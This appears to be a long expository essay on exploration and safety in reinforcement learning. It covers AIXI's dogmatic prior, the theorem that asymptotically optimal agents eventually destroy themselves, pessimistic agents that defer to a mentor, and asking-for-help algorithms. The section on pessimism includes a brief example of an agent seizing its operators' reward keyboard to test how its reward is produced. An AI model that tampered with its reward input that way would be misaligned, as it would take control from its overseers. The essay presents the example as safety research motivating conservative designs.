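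A decoy resembles the false belief in a self-confirming equilibrium, but it does not involve aversion to unknown odds. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every case of several standard kinds of bandit problem. The main exceptions are problems in which varied situations lead the learner to different arms even though it is not trying to explore.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the failure probabilities, and the theorems give little information about that. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be very small. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins reply that even a tiny probability of failure matters, because it makes regret grow in proportion to time. That is right if time has no limit, but if the probability is one in a million and the gap between the arms is 0.1, the expected regret over a million rounds is 0.1, the same as the regret from trying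 the worse arm once. The case for deliberate exploration is much stronger when the options are close and there is little starting evidence, as in the five-trial example, where more than half of the greedy learners eventually give up the better option.

### AIXI, an agent that plans ahead

Even a learner that looks far ahead and accounts for the value of information may still get stuck. The most thorough such learner in theory is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Each environment gets a starting weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI updates the weights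 by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards discounted. This calculation includes everything AIXI might learn along the way and how it could use that knowledge.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although another may do better in a particular environment.

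The length of a program depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine. If the task is only to predict a sequence, this choice matters little, because it changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice can matter much more for AIXI, because for almost any way of behaving, some machine makes AIXI keep behaving that way.

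### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always declining to act. It combines AIXI's ordinary weighted mixture of environments, ξ (the Greek letter xi), with a further hypothesis, ν (nu). Under ν, the world behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent keeps to the policy, but after the first deviation every reward is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The combined prior, which they call dogmatic, gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09.

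The argument then has three steps.

1. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes's rule changes the weight of a hypothesis only if it predicted the evidence better or worse than its rivals did. The weight of ν is therefore still 0.91 after a million steps.
2. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing under ν and at most 1 per step under ξ. Deviating is worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.
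3. If the agent conforms, both hypotheses give the same expected reward. As long as this is above 0.1, it is more than deviating could be worth, and conforming is the only optimal action.

Suppose that declining pays 0.15 a step and that some other action would pay 1. AIXI declines forever, even though it has had no bad luck, has updated its beliefs correctly, and has no aversion to unknown odds. It would consider leaving the policy only if the expected reward for declining fell to 0.1 or lower, because it would then have little reward to lose.

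AIXI takes into account that one deviation would show whether ν is true. But this knowledge is worth little to it, because if ν is true, the deviation loses the agent all future reward, and by the time it learns that ν is true, it can no longer use the knowledge. The square-root agent in the matching game, by contrast, could have tried the high-stakes game for one round and gone back.

AIXI keeps learning in the meantime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for other policies may not.

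The policy can be very poor. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A suitable dogmatic prior keeps AIXI following a policy that gets only every third digit right, for an average reward of 1/3, although guessing at random would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm whose average reward is above zero.

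### How contrived is the prior?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Constructing it requires picking a policy first and then inventing a punishment for leaving it, and no evidence suggests that the world works that way. Leike and Hutter agree that the Turing machine behind the dogmatic prior is unnatural. They hope their result will guide the search for natural Turing machines, but they have no satisfactory definition of "natural".

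One proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate an ordinary reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short translation programs. The dogmatic machine does fairly well on this test. With ε at 0.1, it needs only about 4 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. The program that translates in the other direction must contain a description of the favoured policy, but "always decline" is short. Somebody must also choose the reference machine, which brings back the original problem. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights this required doesn't exist.

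*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that, for prediction, averaging over every universal machine, which may seem fairer than choosing one, produces the same class of priors as choosing one does. Anyone who wants to exclude the bad priors must therefore restrict how much weight each machine can get, and justify the restriction.

A different answer to the charge is that much weaker fears can have the same effect. The weight of 0.91 is so high because the theorem has to hold an agent to a policy that pays barely more than 0.1 when the alternative might pay 1. In general, if conforming is worth v, and deviating would be worth V without the punishment, the agent conforms whenever the feared hypothesis has a weight above

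1 − v/V.

If v is 0.5 and V is 0.6, the values of the safe and risky options in the five-trial example, a weight of just over one sixth is enough to keep the learner on the safe option. Someone who gave a one-in-five probability to ruin from an untested action would not seem dogmatic, and in some situations they would be right. But the weight would never fall, because taking the safe option would produce no evidence against the fear.

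The argument also works with many hypotheses instead of a single strange one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives every environment the agent considers a twin that behaves identically until the agent leaves the policy, and then gives no reward. When ε is 0.1, the twins together start with at least nine tenths of the total weight, and the agent follows the policy as before. Observations it makes while following the policy can't distinguish an environment from its twin.

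The construction requires the agent to think that irreversible ruin is possible. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally if all its hypotheses describe worlds where it can always get from any state to any other, and if it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. AIXI considers all computable environments, including those with no way back, so it cannot rely on this result.

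Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its performance depends on the choice of machine. They conclude the same about a measure of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, which is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but with a dogmatic prior its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. If the measure uses a certain universal prior, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as possible.

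On this view, the trouble comes from a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, while its beliefs still consist mostly of its prior, and its actions may never produce the evidence that would correct those beliefs. A better prior would remove a particular false belief about danger, but the agent would still have no way to discover any others that remain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that additional exploration can overcome a bad prior. However, the agent must be willing to take actions that it expects to be harmful or even disastrous.

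## The view that some false beliefs should stay untested

An agent that explores enough to correct every mistaken fear will also test the fears that are justified. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He could have found out for certain only by jumping. He thought it very unlikely that he would fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

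The three think that an advanced agent would also do well not to investigate some questions, and they support this with a theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that is guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any world a computer program could describe. Under one assumption about the world it is actually in, such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

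### Acting optimally in the end

Theorists call this guarantee asymptotic optimality. The setting is the same as AIXI's. The value of a policy is the discounted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, so like the rewards it lies between 0 and 1. Let V*(t) be the value of the best policy available to the agent at step t, and V(t) the value of what the agent will in fact do. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent is one for which

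V*(t) − V(t) → 0

with probability 1, in every computable environment. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average of this gap over all steps so far has to shrink to zero, so it can go on making costly experiments forever as long as they become rare. In a bandit problem whose arms pay 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3, the strong version requires the probability of picking the better arm to approach 1. The weak version requires only that the share of rounds spent on it does.

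The standard is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent that has fallen down a well meets the standard if it does the best anyone could from the bottom. Regret is stricter because it also includes what the agent lost by falling in. Specialists already knew that agents designed for low regret walk into traps in environments that contain them, and Cohen and colleagues show that even the lenient standard leads to disaster.

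Asymptotic optimality is hard to achieve because it has to hold in every computable environment, and random experiments are not enough to guarantee that. Suppose an agent tries something at random with probability 1/t at step t, and an important feature of its world is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of experimenting at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average the agent will experiment at the right moment only once, however long it runs.

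A few known agents do meet the standard. One uses Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. It draws an environment at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Then it draws again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and following the best policy for it. The agent also draws false environments in which another policy would do better, tries that policy, and finds that it doesn't.

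Two others, BayesExp and Inq, seek information directly. They calculate how much they expect exploring to change their beliefs, though they can't predict the direction. BayesExp explores whenever the expected change exceeds a threshold that falls over time, while Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn over periods of various lengths. Both start with finite uncertainty, so they explore less and less as they learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts future rewards suitably, while BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent are weakly asymptotically optimal.

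### Why such an agent tries everything

The theorem's assumption about the true world, called "No Heaven", excludes worlds in which the agent's value approaches 1, which would mean near-perfect rewards forever. An agent in such a world could safely stop exploring, because no untried option could be noticeably better. The assumption still allows perfect rewards to occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill most of the period the agent cares about.

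Suppose an agent passes the same door every day. It has opened the door ten times, with poor results, and will never open it again. We can show that this agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

1. Imagine a second world that matches the true one in every detail until the agent opens the door for the eleventh time. From then on, every reward is 1. A computer program could describe this world, so the guarantee has to hold there too.
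2. Since the agent never opens the door an eleventh time, it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
3. In the second world, opening the door is worth 1 every time the agent passes it. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual value stays below some level short of 1. The gap between the two therefore never closes, and the guarantee fails.

An agent with the guarantee must therefore open the door infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues use induction to extend the argument from single actions to any finite course of action that a program could specify, as long as the occasion for it keeps recurring. They call the result the "Try Everything" lemma. For weakly optimal agents, the lemma covers only occasions that continue to make up a positive share of all steps.

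Suppose destruction stays within the agent's reach, meaning that the agent keeps encountering recognizable situations in which some fixed course of action would destroy it with probability at least ε. By the lemma, it takes that course again and again. Its chance of surviving n such trials is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that bound is about 37% after 100 trials and 0.004% after 1,000. So either the agent destroys itself or destruction passes out of its reach. The proof doesn't depend on the event being destruction, so it applies to any event.

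The theorem covers Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq because all three are asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues add that these agents try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. They also ran the three agents on a small grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and the agents explored until they fell into the traps.

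### How far the theorem reaches

A chess program could lose the ability to destroy itself and still play as well as before. But Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world with no means of destroying itself could do very little, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, as staff at psychiatric hospitals know. An agent that put a fence along a cliff would still be able to destroy itself as long as it could take the fence down and jump.

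The theorem has no timescale, so an agent could survive longer than any real machine will run without contradicting it. The theorem also depends heavily on requiring success in every computable world. The child had seen plenty of things fall, and most people would call that sufficient evidence about jumping. It can never be sufficient for an agent with the full guarantee, because the same evidence fits a world in which the next jump leads to heaven. That world is the counterpart of the hell in the dogmatic prior, and only a trial can rule out either. An agent whose designers settled for a weaker guarantee could dismiss both without a trial.

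Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption is more misleading than most simplifications because it ignores the mistakes that matter most, which are the ones that can't be undone. By comparison, an algorithm that wrongly assumes the noise in its data follows a bell curve will often do only slightly worse on real data.

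AIXI does not have the guarantee, and may stop exploring altogether. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and they give a small example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the date will never come, and one quarter that it has already come. Reward at each step counts for 0.9 times as much as at the step before. Suppose the agent tries the second action once at the start, keeps to it if it gets a reward, and otherwise returns to the first for good. This plan is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying the second action. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date will never come is then 102/103, and a further trial is worth at most 0.46. If the agent never tries again and the date turns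 out to be step 5,000, it will miss out on half a point at every step from then on and never know. Stopping would still have been right given what the agent knew, even though a trial in this example loses only a little reward, and the case for stopping is stronger when a trial might be fatal.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Designers who want an agent to leave some things untested need to decide which ones. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealized pessimistic learner that avoids doing anything unprecedented unless it is confident of the outcome. Its degree of pessimism, β, can be set between 0 and 1.

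Like AIXI, the agent has a large set of world-models and updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule. At each step it ranks them from most to least probable and takes models from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It values each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it, and picks the policy for which this worst case is best. In symbols, the value of its choice is

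Y = max over policies π of [ min over the selected models ν of V(π, ν) ].

Take an agent with four models and two plans.

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 |

On average the new plan is worth 0.78 and the familiar one 0.48, so an agent that maximized expected reward would choose the new plan. If β is 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to include A, B and C. The new plan's worst case is then 0 and the familiar plan's is 0.4, so the agent stays with the familiar plan. If β is 0.85, the agent only has to include A and B. The new plan's worst case is then 0.8, so the agent chooses the new plan.

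Left to itself, a very pessimistic agent would hardly ever learn anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a person or a trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent keeps a second set of models, which describe how the mentor might behave, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to hand over, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their probabilities, and works out the value X of that way of behaving in that world. It also draws a random positive number Z, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. It defers to the mentor if

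X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

With β at 0.95 in the example, Y is 0.4. If the agent draws model A and a mentor-model worth 0.7 in it, the agent defers if Z is below 0.3, which has a probability of 15%. The more the mentor might gain over the agent's own cautious plan, the more likely the agent is to defer. It always defers if every plan has a worst case of 0. This is a safer use of Thompson sampling because an optimistic draw leads the agent to ask for help, whereas a standard Thompson sampling agent would try the plan itself.

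### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent will defer to the mentor at any given step goes to zero. Both results assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are among the models the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

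This is because the agent keeps deferring, with some probability, as long as a plausible pair of models implies that the mentor would do better. Each time it defers, it observes the results of the mentor's actions. If the prediction is wrong, it gradually becomes less probable. If it is right, all the agent's top-ranked models, including the most pessimistic, eventually assign the same value to the mentor's policy. The agent could then adopt that policy itself, so whatever it chooses must be at least as good.

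The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. Whatever the value of β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half. The agent knows both options well because the mentor has shown it both, so its pessimism about unknown dangers doesn't stop it from preferring the better one.

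### Leaving precedents alone

The other main theorem concerns safety. Take any event that has never happened, such as the opening of a certain floodgate. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Either the mentor does so or nobody does. The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole life is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the probability it gave the true world-model at the start and c is a positive number that depends on the event. The proof again uses an imaginary copy of the true world.

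1. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens. After that, it predicts a reward of 0 forever. At the start, its probability is c times that of the true model.
2. As long as the event has not happened, both models have predicted everything equally well, so this ratio stays the same. Misleading evidence may lower both probabilities, but only so far. The chance that the true model ever falls to a tenth of its initial probability is at most one in ten, the chance that it falls to a hundredth is at most one in a hundred, and so on.
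3. If the copy's probability is above 1 − β, the agent cannot leave it out, because the models it leaves out have a combined probability below 1 − β. Any plan that begins by causing the event then has a worst case of 0. The agent chooses a plan with a better worst case if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

The copy works like the hell hypothesis in the dogmatic prior. It is false for many harmless events, but the agent never gets evidence against it. The same state of belief that held AIXI to a poor policy keeps the floodgate shut here. Cohen and Hutter rely on this belief because designers cannot list every disaster in advance. The theorem covers events that nobody has thought to describe, and even disasters that nobody would recognize at once.

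It requires a limit on how complicated the event is, because the agent's set of models has to include the imaginary copy, and a program for the copy must check at every step whether the event has happened. If the agent considers only models that run within a certain time, the check must also fit within that time. The limit matters most for delayed harm. Taking an action that will probably cause a disaster in ten years is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent acts, but recognizing it could take far more computation than recognizing the disaster.

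One corollary is that the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, again provided that a program can check this with little enough computation. Another is that causing an unprecedented event probably doesn't help the agent achieve anything else, since it expects no reward afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example of an experiment that people would not want an agent to run. Suppose that operators type in the agent's rewards at a keyboard. One model might be that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another that it depends only on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. In an online discussion, Cohen argues that an advanced agent with a long horizon would probably think the test worthwhile even if it considered the first model quite a bit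 more plausible, as long as it lost little by running the test. If the pessimistic agent has both models in its selected set, it values the seizure no more highly than it would under the first model alone, which is presumably not much. The second model may well be true, in which case the agent is missing out on reward, but its operators would still prefer it not to find out. Cohen and Hutter don't regard this argument as settled, and say that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

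### What the agent stays wrong about

The performance results depend on a lemma about prediction. Under this lemma, the models near the top of the agent's ranking come to predict correctly the results of the agent's own policy and of any other policy it has a lasting chance of imitating, such as the mentor's, which it follows when it hands over to the mentor. The lemma does not cover actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes. Evidence about familiar actions may still improve the agent's beliefs about unfamiliar ones, since a good model of fire also covers bigger fires, but this is not guaranteed.

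Suppose the agent and the mentor always use a route worth 0.6 per step, while another route, which neither has taken, is worth 0.9. The agent's only reason to avoid the new route is the possibility that it leads to permanent ruin. An agent that maximized expected reward would take the new route if it gave this possibility a probability below one third, since two thirds of 0.9 is 0.6. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.99 avoids the new route whenever the probability is above 1%. If it gives ruin a probability of 2%, it stays on the old route and earns 0.3 less at every step than it could. The probability remains at 2% because neither the agent nor the mentor tries the new route.

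If fears with a probability of 2% come true 2% of the time, one in fifty bold agents is ruined and the other forty-nine increase their reward by half. Bold agents therefore average a reward of 0.88, compared with 0.6 for cautious ones. But 0 is the lowest reward the scale allows, and it may stand for a broken vacuum cleaner or a poisoned water supply. The argument for leaving the belief untested is weak if the worst outcome is a broken vacuum cleaner, but strong if the harm would fall on people whose losses the reward does not measure.

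The main practical difficulty is choosing β. In the safety bound, the product c·w is the agent's initial probability for the imaginary copy. If this is one in a million, guaranteeing a 99% chance of respecting the precedent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first, which could bring the probability of the true model close to 1. That raises w but leaves c unchanged, because the copy's probability rises in proportion to the true model's. If the agent gives less probability to more complicated models, as AIXI does, then c shrinks with the complexity of the event. An event that adds twenty bits to the program has a c of about one in a million. The bound may be far too cautious, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a lower β would be safe.

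Cohen has acknowledged that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety, and that it might never become much better than people. One critic went further, suggesting that such an agent might end up always deferring to its mentor. The theorem on requests rules that out in the long run, but doesn't limit how long that could take. The same critic doubted that any method without any information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

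Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about moderate levels of caution. They tentatively suggest that people very often fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given the evidence available to them. An agent with a β of 0.99 could be expected to exploit such patterns. But their suggestion is a guess about people, and the only mentor they prove the agent can outperform is the coin-flipper, who is easy to beat.

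Another critic objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen replied that the mentor only has to act safely, which is much easier. A cook may not know that two cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, but if the cook has never mixed them, an agent that respects the cook's precedents won't either. Cohen added that, by the corollary about unprecedented events, the agent would not aim to kill everyone even if its mentor would. Both replies hold with high probability, for a high enough β and for events within the complexity limit, but they cover only the first occurrence of an event. If the cook once mixes the products by an open window without harm, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from mixing them in a closed kitchen, unless "mixing them in a closed kitchen" counts as a separate event that is simple enough to have its own copy in the agent's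 set.

No one can build the agent as described because its calculations are generally intractable. In *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) restates the safety result and says the approach needs better ways of measuring uncertainty. A practical system would select its models by estimated probabilities, and if it greatly underestimated the probability of a real danger, it would leave that danger out of its worst case. So it could be too bold about some things while remaining too timid about others.

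Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake might break an arm but not a neck. Meanwhile, the child learns enough to judge later, without their help, which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

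## The view that a cautious learner can ask for help instead

A child who finds a mushroom in the woods can eat it and risk poisoning, leave it alone and never learn whether it was edible, or ask a parent. Several researchers think a learning machine should also be able to ask for help, so that it doesn't have to choose between reckless trial and lasting error.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme form of that choice, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action gives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other gives 0. The two actions look alike and neither can be undone, so a learner on its own can only guess. A learner that can ask someone who knows the right action needs to ask only once.

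The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter already relied on a mentor. Other results deal with how many questions a learner needs to ask and how good the answers have to be.

### Asking when there is most to learn

Cohen and colleagues show that agents which explore enough to be asymptotically optimal end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Like the pessimistic agent, Mentee has hypotheses about the world and the mentor, but when it acts alone, it maximizes expected reward instead of assuming the worst. The probability that it hands control to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn.

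It measures learning by how far its beliefs move. For each possible length m of a lesson, Mentee estimates V(m), the information it expects to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps, and computes

min{1, (η/m)·V(m)},

where η is a constant that the designers choose. The probability of deferring is a weighted average of these numbers over all lengths, with short lessons counting most. The average also includes estimates from the last few steps, which makes Mentee likely to finish a lesson that it has begun.

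Suppose Mentee had AIXI's dogmatic prior, with a weight of 0.91 on the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy leads to hell. AIXI never tested this hypothesis, but Mentee values information for its own sake. If Mentee thinks the mentor may depart from the policy, it expects to learn up to 0.44 bits from seeing what happens next, so it has a reason to let the mentor act. If the mentor does depart and ordinary rewards follow, Mentee can reject the hypothesis.

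Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee has the same two long-run guarantees as the pessimistic agent: it defers less and less, and it does at least as well as its mentor. The proof again assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about the world and the mentor. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If it starts with 50 bits and each lesson removes half a bit on average, it can expect at most 100 lessons. Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

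Mentee was tested on the grid of permanent traps that caught Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent. The grid was ten squares by ten, and each square was equally likely to hold a dispenser or a trap. Dispensers gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than all three rivals. It also earned more than its mentor, because it could return to a dispenser on purpose. It deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of its steps.

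The rival agents had no mentor, so the experiment mainly shows the value of having a mentor who knows where every trap is. A comparison with an agent that asked the same mentor at random moments would have been a better test of Mentee's rule for asking. Mentee also has no general guarantee of safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it acts alone it may generalize badly from what it has seen and make a disastrous mistake.

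### An adviser who avoids traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) makes safety part of the rule for when the agent acts alone. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how an adviser would behave in it. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every situation it must have at least a small fixed probability of taking a best action.

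The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the adviser act and updates its probabilities. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

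In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, action 1 leads to heaven and the adviser always takes it. Under the second, the same is true of action 2. At first neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates to the adviser. When the adviser takes action 1, the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero, and the agent then knows to take action 1 itself.

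Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the agent plans. If its horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on total regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, grows by a factor of 1,000, and the typical number of delegations grows by a factor of about 10. The average loss per step and the rate of asking therefore shrink towards zero as the horizon grows. Because regret is measured against the best possible policy, the agent may end up far better than its adviser. In a bandit problem with no traps, even an adviser who acts at random meets the conditions for these bounds.

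The main limitation is that the learner needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the bound on regret, and a list that covered everything a surgical robot might encounter would be very long.

### Chances multiplied together

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't need a list of possible worlds. In each round it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving every round is the product of these payoffs, so an agent with a 99.9% chance in each of 1,000 rounds has a 37% chance of surviving them all.

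Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving to the end minus the agent's. Work on bandit problems usually requires only that the average loss per round shrink to zero. Here the total loss must go to zero, because small losses in many rounds can still add up to near-certain catastrophe. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes a payoff, since in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

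Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose rate of asking for help goes to zero, there are problems in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe although the mentor is certain to avoid one. To construct such problems, they divide the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the algorithm can't use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in the next.

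Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the dangerous action carries a risk of at most one in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplained, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. Each error adds little risk, but about 450,000 of them reduce the agent's chance of survival to roughly one in 77,000.

Two assumptions remove the difficulty. Plaut and colleagues call one of them local generalization. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation y, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most

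L × distance(x, y),

for some constant L. A doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, for instance, is probably still good for a spot of 3.1 millimetres.

The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The class meets this assumption if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the situations can force on the best possible learner. If the situations do not cluster too tightly, a finite VC dimension is also enough. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. Rules of the form "operate if the reading is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule operates at a low reading and holds back at a higher one. The impossible cases require classes with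 no finite dimension.

The algorithm combines two kinds of question. It asks at random moments, and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It then picks a policy according to the weights, but before acting on it, looks for an earlier situation nearby in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If it finds none within a distance ε, it asks again. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule keeps each mistake cheap, so that

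added risk ≤ L × ε × number of mistakes.

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and there are five mistakes, the added risk of catastrophe is at most 5%. As runs get longer, the designers choose a smaller ε, and both total regret and the rate of asking for help go to zero.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may do little else that is useful. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to irreversible environments where the agent must also earn rewards and never returns to the start. They measure the agent's regret, which is the gap between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is almost one point per round, yet the agent would still be a success under asymptotic optimality.

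The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. Take any standard algorithm that learns from seeing the correct action in every round. Let it ask at random in a small share of rounds and learn only from those. It still makes few mistakes.
2. Add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations. The algorithm now avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
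3. Leave the algorithm as it is. Because it never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including "drifting away from where the mentor would have gone". Drifting costs at most one point in each remaining round, so over T rounds the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in avoiding catastrophe.

Since the regret in avoiding catastrophe shrinks as T grows, the regret in reward grows more slowly than T. The number of questions does too. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, then both are at most of the order of

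T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving aside constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, this comes to about 32,000 questions if n is 1, but about 530,000 if n is 10. To bring the rate of asking down to 1%, the agent would need 10⁸ rounds in the one-dimensional case and 10⁴⁴ in the ten-dimensional one. Plaut and colleagues themselves call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n. The agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, and they expect that a stock of earlier examples would reduce the number considerably. As it stands, the theorem establishes that an agent can become self-sufficient without reckless trials, but not that it can do so within a useful time.

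### What the mentor gets wrong

A learner that asks for help gets evidence about the options its mentor takes, so asking corrects its excess caution only where the mentor is less cautious and is right to be. Suppose again that a familiar route is worth 0.6 per step and a route that nobody has tried is worth 0.9. If the mentor avoids the new route out of an unfounded fear, the agent in the 2025 paper, which never sees rewards, will avoid it too. It will have no regret, because its performance is compared with the mentor's. Kosoy's guarantee does not apply here, because this mentor never takes the best action. Mentee might try the new route by itself if the expected reward were high enough, but it would then be exploring without the mentor's protection.

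A mentor may also be too bold. The guarantee against catastrophe means little if the mentor is likely to cause one, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. But the mentor need not recognize every danger, as the example of the cook and the cleaning products showed. For that reason, Cohen and colleagues have the mentor choose actions instead of vetoing the agent's.

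Errors that follow a pattern do less harm, because the learner can correct for them. But *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can then fall into a pessimism trap about whether to ask. Suppose that an expert forecasts temperatures 3 degrees too high, with a little random error, for an average squared error of 10. The learner's own forecasts have an error of 4, and consulting the expert adds a penalty of 1. With the bias removed, the expert's error would be only 1, so asking would give a total of 2, well below the learner's 4. A learner that has not yet worked out the correction sees a total of 11 instead. If it stops asking, it gets no more of the answers from which it could learn the correction.

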